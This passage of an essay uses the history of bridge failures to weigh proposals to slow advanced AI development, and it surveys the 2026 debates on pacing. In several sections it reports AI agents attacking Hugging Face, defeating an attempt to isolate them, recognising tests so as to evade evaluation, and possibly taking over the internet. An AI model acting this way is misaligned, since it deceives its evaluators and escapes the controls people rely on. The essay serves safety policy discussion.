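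The Tay Bridge collapse shows that a rule can come long before a theory, but AI developers do not yet have a comparable rule. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to address threats such as adversarial examples where appropriate, but those duties do not apply yet, and the Act sets no figure like the 56-pound rule for wind. Developers test for reward hacking and other misbehaviour, but they have no agreed test that every new model must pass.

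## Does the bridge record argue for taking decades over advanced AI?

The history of bridge failures suggests an argument for developing very capable AI slowly:

1. Larger or different systems can fail in ways that tests on earlier systems miss.
2. Engineers took decades to understand each new failure mode of bridges.
3. They learned mostly from failures that society survived.
4. Society might not survive some failures of very capable AI.
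5. Developers should therefore spread the arrival of such AI over decades.

Several people have made parts of this argument for different purposes. In 2018, the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan pointed out that people built bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some fell in unforeseen ways. In the extract in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*, he writes that people now build large decision-making systems in a similar way, without established principles of analysis and design. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering, not a delay. Civil engineering did not begin with plans for an artificial bricklayer, and he thought the pursuit of humanlike AI distracted from developing the new field.

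Nathan Garland, an Australian mathematician, uses the Tacoma Narrows collapse to question scaling laws, the formulas that AI developers use to predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, is more pessimistic. He thinks people could work out how to align AI in about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. But if developers run a misaligned system capable of killing everyone, nobody will be left to try again. He calls the first run of a system this capable the "first critical try".

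Others think alignment may be no harder than inventing the steam engine. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, replies that even this would be too hard if the first serious mistake were fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. The vehicle had no brakes because no earlier steam engine had needed them, and according to one story Cugnot drove it into a wall.

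### Larger systems and new failure modes

Several bridges failed in ways that earlier ones had not, sometimes after only a small increase in size. The Quebec Bridge's main span was only slightly longer than those of the Forth Bridge, but its chords were far larger than any column in the American tests. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was shorter than the Golden Gate Bridge but much narrower for its length. Designers had to know which measurement mattered to tell whether earlier experience still applied.

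AI developers have the same difficulty. They usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it, but other changes can matter more. The boat that circled for points in 2016 could do nothing outside its game. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could use software tools and message each other, and they could not have carried out the attack without these abilities, however large the model behind them.

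Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks researchers could learn little about later models from early ones, which were too simple. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight. But if the models of 2023 could not reveal the problems of 2026, the same may be true of current models and their successors.

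Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear first in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a model can behave well to deceive its developers only if it is capable enough to work out that this would be useful. Researchers could try to produce such behaviour earlier in weaker models, but they would have to guess correctly which problems to look for.

Some things change gradually with size, however. The constants in Gao's formula for reward hacking vary smoothly with model size, and the fixes that Anthropic's agents found also worked on somewhat larger models. AI developers also train many small models before a large one, whereas bridge builders seldom tested anything close to the size of their next bridge. The bridge record gives good reason to expect some new failure modes in more capable AI, but we can't use it to estimate how many.

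### How much faster AI research can go

In the seven bridge cases, the median time from the first sign of a failure mode to a theory of it was 58 years, but the median time from a collapse to a rule was only 4 years. The record therefore supports taking decades over advanced AI only if developers need a theory that predicts a failure, and not just a rule that guards against it.

The delays also reflect how few people worked on these problems and how little data they had. Research on flutter slowed for a dozen years after 1950, even though the Tacoma collapse was still recent. Data accumulated slowly because large bridges took years to build and seldom failed.

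Software is much quicker to test than bridge parts. Running all 1,601 methods that Anthropic's agents tried would take about a month on a single chip. After the Quebec collapse, the Phoenix company took more than two months to test one model column.

A developer can also run the same model on a million test cases. If it fails in each case with probability p, the chance that it passes all n cases is

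(1 − p)ⁿ

When n is a million, this chance is 5% if p is about 3 in a million, so a million tests without a failure make a higher failure rate unlikely. But a rate of 3 in a million would still mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The calculation also holds only if real use resembles the tests. The Dee Bridge carried trains for six months, but it broke under the first train after Stephenson's men covered the deck with stone.

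Researchers sometimes have to wait for a new condition like this to occur, and faster research does not shorten the wait. If W is the waiting time, R is the time spent on research, and AI makes research s times faster, the total is

T = W + R/s

Suppose understanding a failure mode took 30 years, 10 of waiting and 20 of research. Research ten times as fast would cut the total to 10 + 20/10 = 12 years, and research a hundred times as fast would cut it to 10.2. The 10 and 20 are invented, since nobody has divided the delays for real bridges this way.

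The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example of such waiting in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a system that plays board games, became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because they have to drive on real roads and each expansion of the trials has to be safe.

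AI could also shorten the wait by producing new kinds of models sooner, but this would not make the models safer. If AI made everything ten times faster, researchers would need 3 years instead of 30, but dangerous systems would also arrive ten times sooner. Safety improves only if research on failures speeds up more than the development of new models. Amodei fears that development is speeding up more. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build its successors.

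### One critical try

When SpaceX's first Starship rocket to attempt a full flight blew up in April 2023, Yudkowsky used the failure to argue that people cannot get something so difficult right the first time, and that alignment would be harder. Critics replied that SpaceX had chosen not to spend the extra time and money, since nobody was on board and the company could try again.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that deploying powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as getting a rocket with twice the thrust of any earlier one to fly correctly the first time. He argued that the difficulty would then depend on how much avoiding failure adds to the cost. If it adds 10%, developers can manage it. If it doubles the cost, they have a problem but are nowhere near doom, and if it multiplies the cost by ten, they face a hard political problem. Christiano also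 objected that Yudkowsky's argument confuses having no chance to experiment with having no chance to retry after a failure. An engineer who must avoid even one crash can still test engines, models and smaller rockets.

The Wright brothers worked this way. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, had died after losing control in the air, so they set out to solve the problem of control before adding an engine. They flew their gliders as kites, stayed low over soft sand and built a wind tunnel when they found the published tables were wrong. These experiments taught them most of what they needed to know at little risk. But the experiments did not make flying safe, and in 1908 a passenger died when Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration.

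Engineers can sometimes push a structure toward failure and stop in time. Arup could safely add walkers to the Millennium Bridge until it swayed violently, because the sway died away when the walkers stopped. A similar test on the Silver Bridge would have destroyed it, because removing the traffic could not have stopped the crack once it began to spread rapidly. The safety of provoking a failure in an AI system therefore depends partly on whether developers can still stop the system once the failure begins.

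Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if people can learn much less from safe experiments about alignment than about other engineering problems. He finds this conceivable but would bet against it. Dickens finds it likely, because people cannot predict how a system that can out-think them will behave. One reply is that developers will probably reach such a system gradually, through many slightly weaker ones.

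The argument for taking decades assumes that safe experiments reveal the dangers of advanced AI, but only slowly. That position falls between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's, neither of which leads directly to a schedule of decades. Yudkowsky thinks a single critical try would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited time to prepare. If Christiano is right that safe experiments reveal most of the problems, a few years of careful work might be enough.

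People also disagree about how bad a failure could be. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far worse than any bridge collapse, but society would survive it and could learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, so they expect people to stay in control, though they admit they cannot be certain. The argument for taking decades requires only that society might not survive a failure, but the less likely that is, the harder it is to justify such a long delay.

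### AI systems that recognise tests

Unlike a girder, which bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, an AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's warning that powerful models may evade assessments.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1 test in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no amount of testing will reveal the problem, and the calculation for a million clean tests no longer applies. Several years of such results would only make developers more confident in an unsafe model.

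Researchers can respond by examining more than the model's answers. At OpenAI, a pattern of activity inside some models revealed emergent misalignment before ordinary tests did. Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access and can study how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to accept them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

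More time would help with this problem if researchers used it to improve methods of looking inside models, but not if they only ran more of the same tests.

### Safety margins for AI

The 56-pound wind rule protected bridges for eighty years before Davenport published a theory of gusts. A similar margin for AI could guard against failures that nobody can yet predict, but it is hard to say what that margin would consist of. Factors of safety work for bridges because doubling the load on a beam doubles the stress, but nobody has a comparable measure for the demands on an AI system.

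OpenAI has suggested a possible starting point. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Most models use pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4.

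Altman and Brockman want developers to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set thresholds that no model may cross until its developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, they would mainly require that people can still monitor the model. These thresholds could work as checkpoints, but they do not yet provide a factor of safety. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its perplexity falls by a tenth, so a regulator could not say how far below a dangerous level a model would have to stay.

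Another kind of margin limits the damage when something goes wrong, as spare bars in a bridge chain do. Narayanan and Kapoor list several methods from other fields. A fail-safe puts a faulty system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set limit, and some stock exchanges have used circuit breakers to halt trading since the Flash Crash of 2010. Under the principle of least privilege, each system gets access only to what it needs for its task. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

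Developers could use all of these safeguards without a theory of why models misbehave. But unlike a spare bar, which only has to carry a load, the safeguards may also have to withstand a system that is looking for a way around them. The attempt to isolate OpenAI's agents failed this way. To set a reliable margin, developers would have to test the safeguards against models that are trying to defeat them, preferably models more capable than the ones the safeguards will contain.

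### Years without a failure

Bridge builders often had decades to study a new type of bridge, but a long run of successes made them less careful. AI companies could make the same mistake. If a safeguard seems unnecessary after ten years without an accident, a company might remove it to save money, as Moisseiff did with the stiffening trusses at Tacoma.

Taking longer over advanced AI lowers the total risk only if developers use the time to make each generation safer. Suppose each new generation carries a 1% chance of a disaster that society would not survive. Over ten generations, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, whether the generations take 5 years or 50. If developers lower the risk of each generation to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1%.

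The work that made bridges safer often took much less than a decade. Arup measured the force that walkers exerted on the Millennium Bridge within months, and Merrison's committee introduced independent checks of box girders within a few years. Amodei thinks a slowdown in AI is worthwhile only if companies use it well. According to NDTV Profit, his four priorities for them are to run their training and security more carefully, improve alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside models, and develop better tests.

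### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will take decades to change society even if nobody slows it down. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Electric motors barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to rearrange whole factories to benefit from them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

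Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals reason to adopt new systems cautiously. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will get much of the learning time that proponents of the bridge argument want without an official slowdown.

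They assume, however, that most of the risk comes from using AI systems, not from developing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for that kind of work. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for other organisations to adapt. In October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model had designed more efficient quantum circuits. A program scored each design, and no human intervened between attempts.

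Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. They recommend making society more resilient to failures of any kind, rather than imposing drastic restrictions. They argue that restrictions designed for uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with familiar problems such as inequality.

Resilience is compatible with a slower pace. After the Silver Bridge fell, American engineers both required tougher steel and encouraged designs that could survive the loss of a part. Resilience also protects against failures nobody has predicted, but only if they leave enough of society intact to recover.

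### The delays proposed in 2026

Most proposals from AI companies and their employees in 2026 were far more modest than a delay of decades. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to control how fast the frontier (the most capable models at any time) advances, and asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* notes that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

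A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is one reason to ask governments for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Yudkowsky objects to temporary delays because he expects several other groups to be able to build equally dangerous systems about two years after the first. In his view, even a delay by all the leading companies would only postpone the problem unless progress in computer chips and software also stopped.

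In September, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. On 30 November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help improve future models.

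Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 km/h, but that it needs to stop.

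Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it is building its own successors. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's "year or two". The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep developing the next model with help from older ones while they waited.

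Amodei rejects a complete pause. He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right about that, many people would die during a delay of decades from diseases that AI could have cured, so supporters of the delay would have to show that it prevents an even greater loss. But as Mowshowitz points out, Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely.

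Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently.

Engineers sometimes needed only a year or two to deal with a bridge failure they had already seen, as at the Tay and Millennium bridges, but they needed longer to develop a theory of fatigue or flutter. Amodei's "year or two" is therefore more likely to be enough to fix the problems that current models have already shown than to discover what more capable ones will do.

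Amodei and OpenAI also propose rules that do not depend on a fixed number of years. Both would require a developer to show that its safeguards were good enough before a model could pass a certain level of capability. This would suit failure modes that take very different lengths of time to understand, as those of bridges did. However, Diario TI notes that Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be, and OpenAI gives no figures either. Until someone sets the thresholds, nobody can say whether such a rule would delay a model by weeks or decades.
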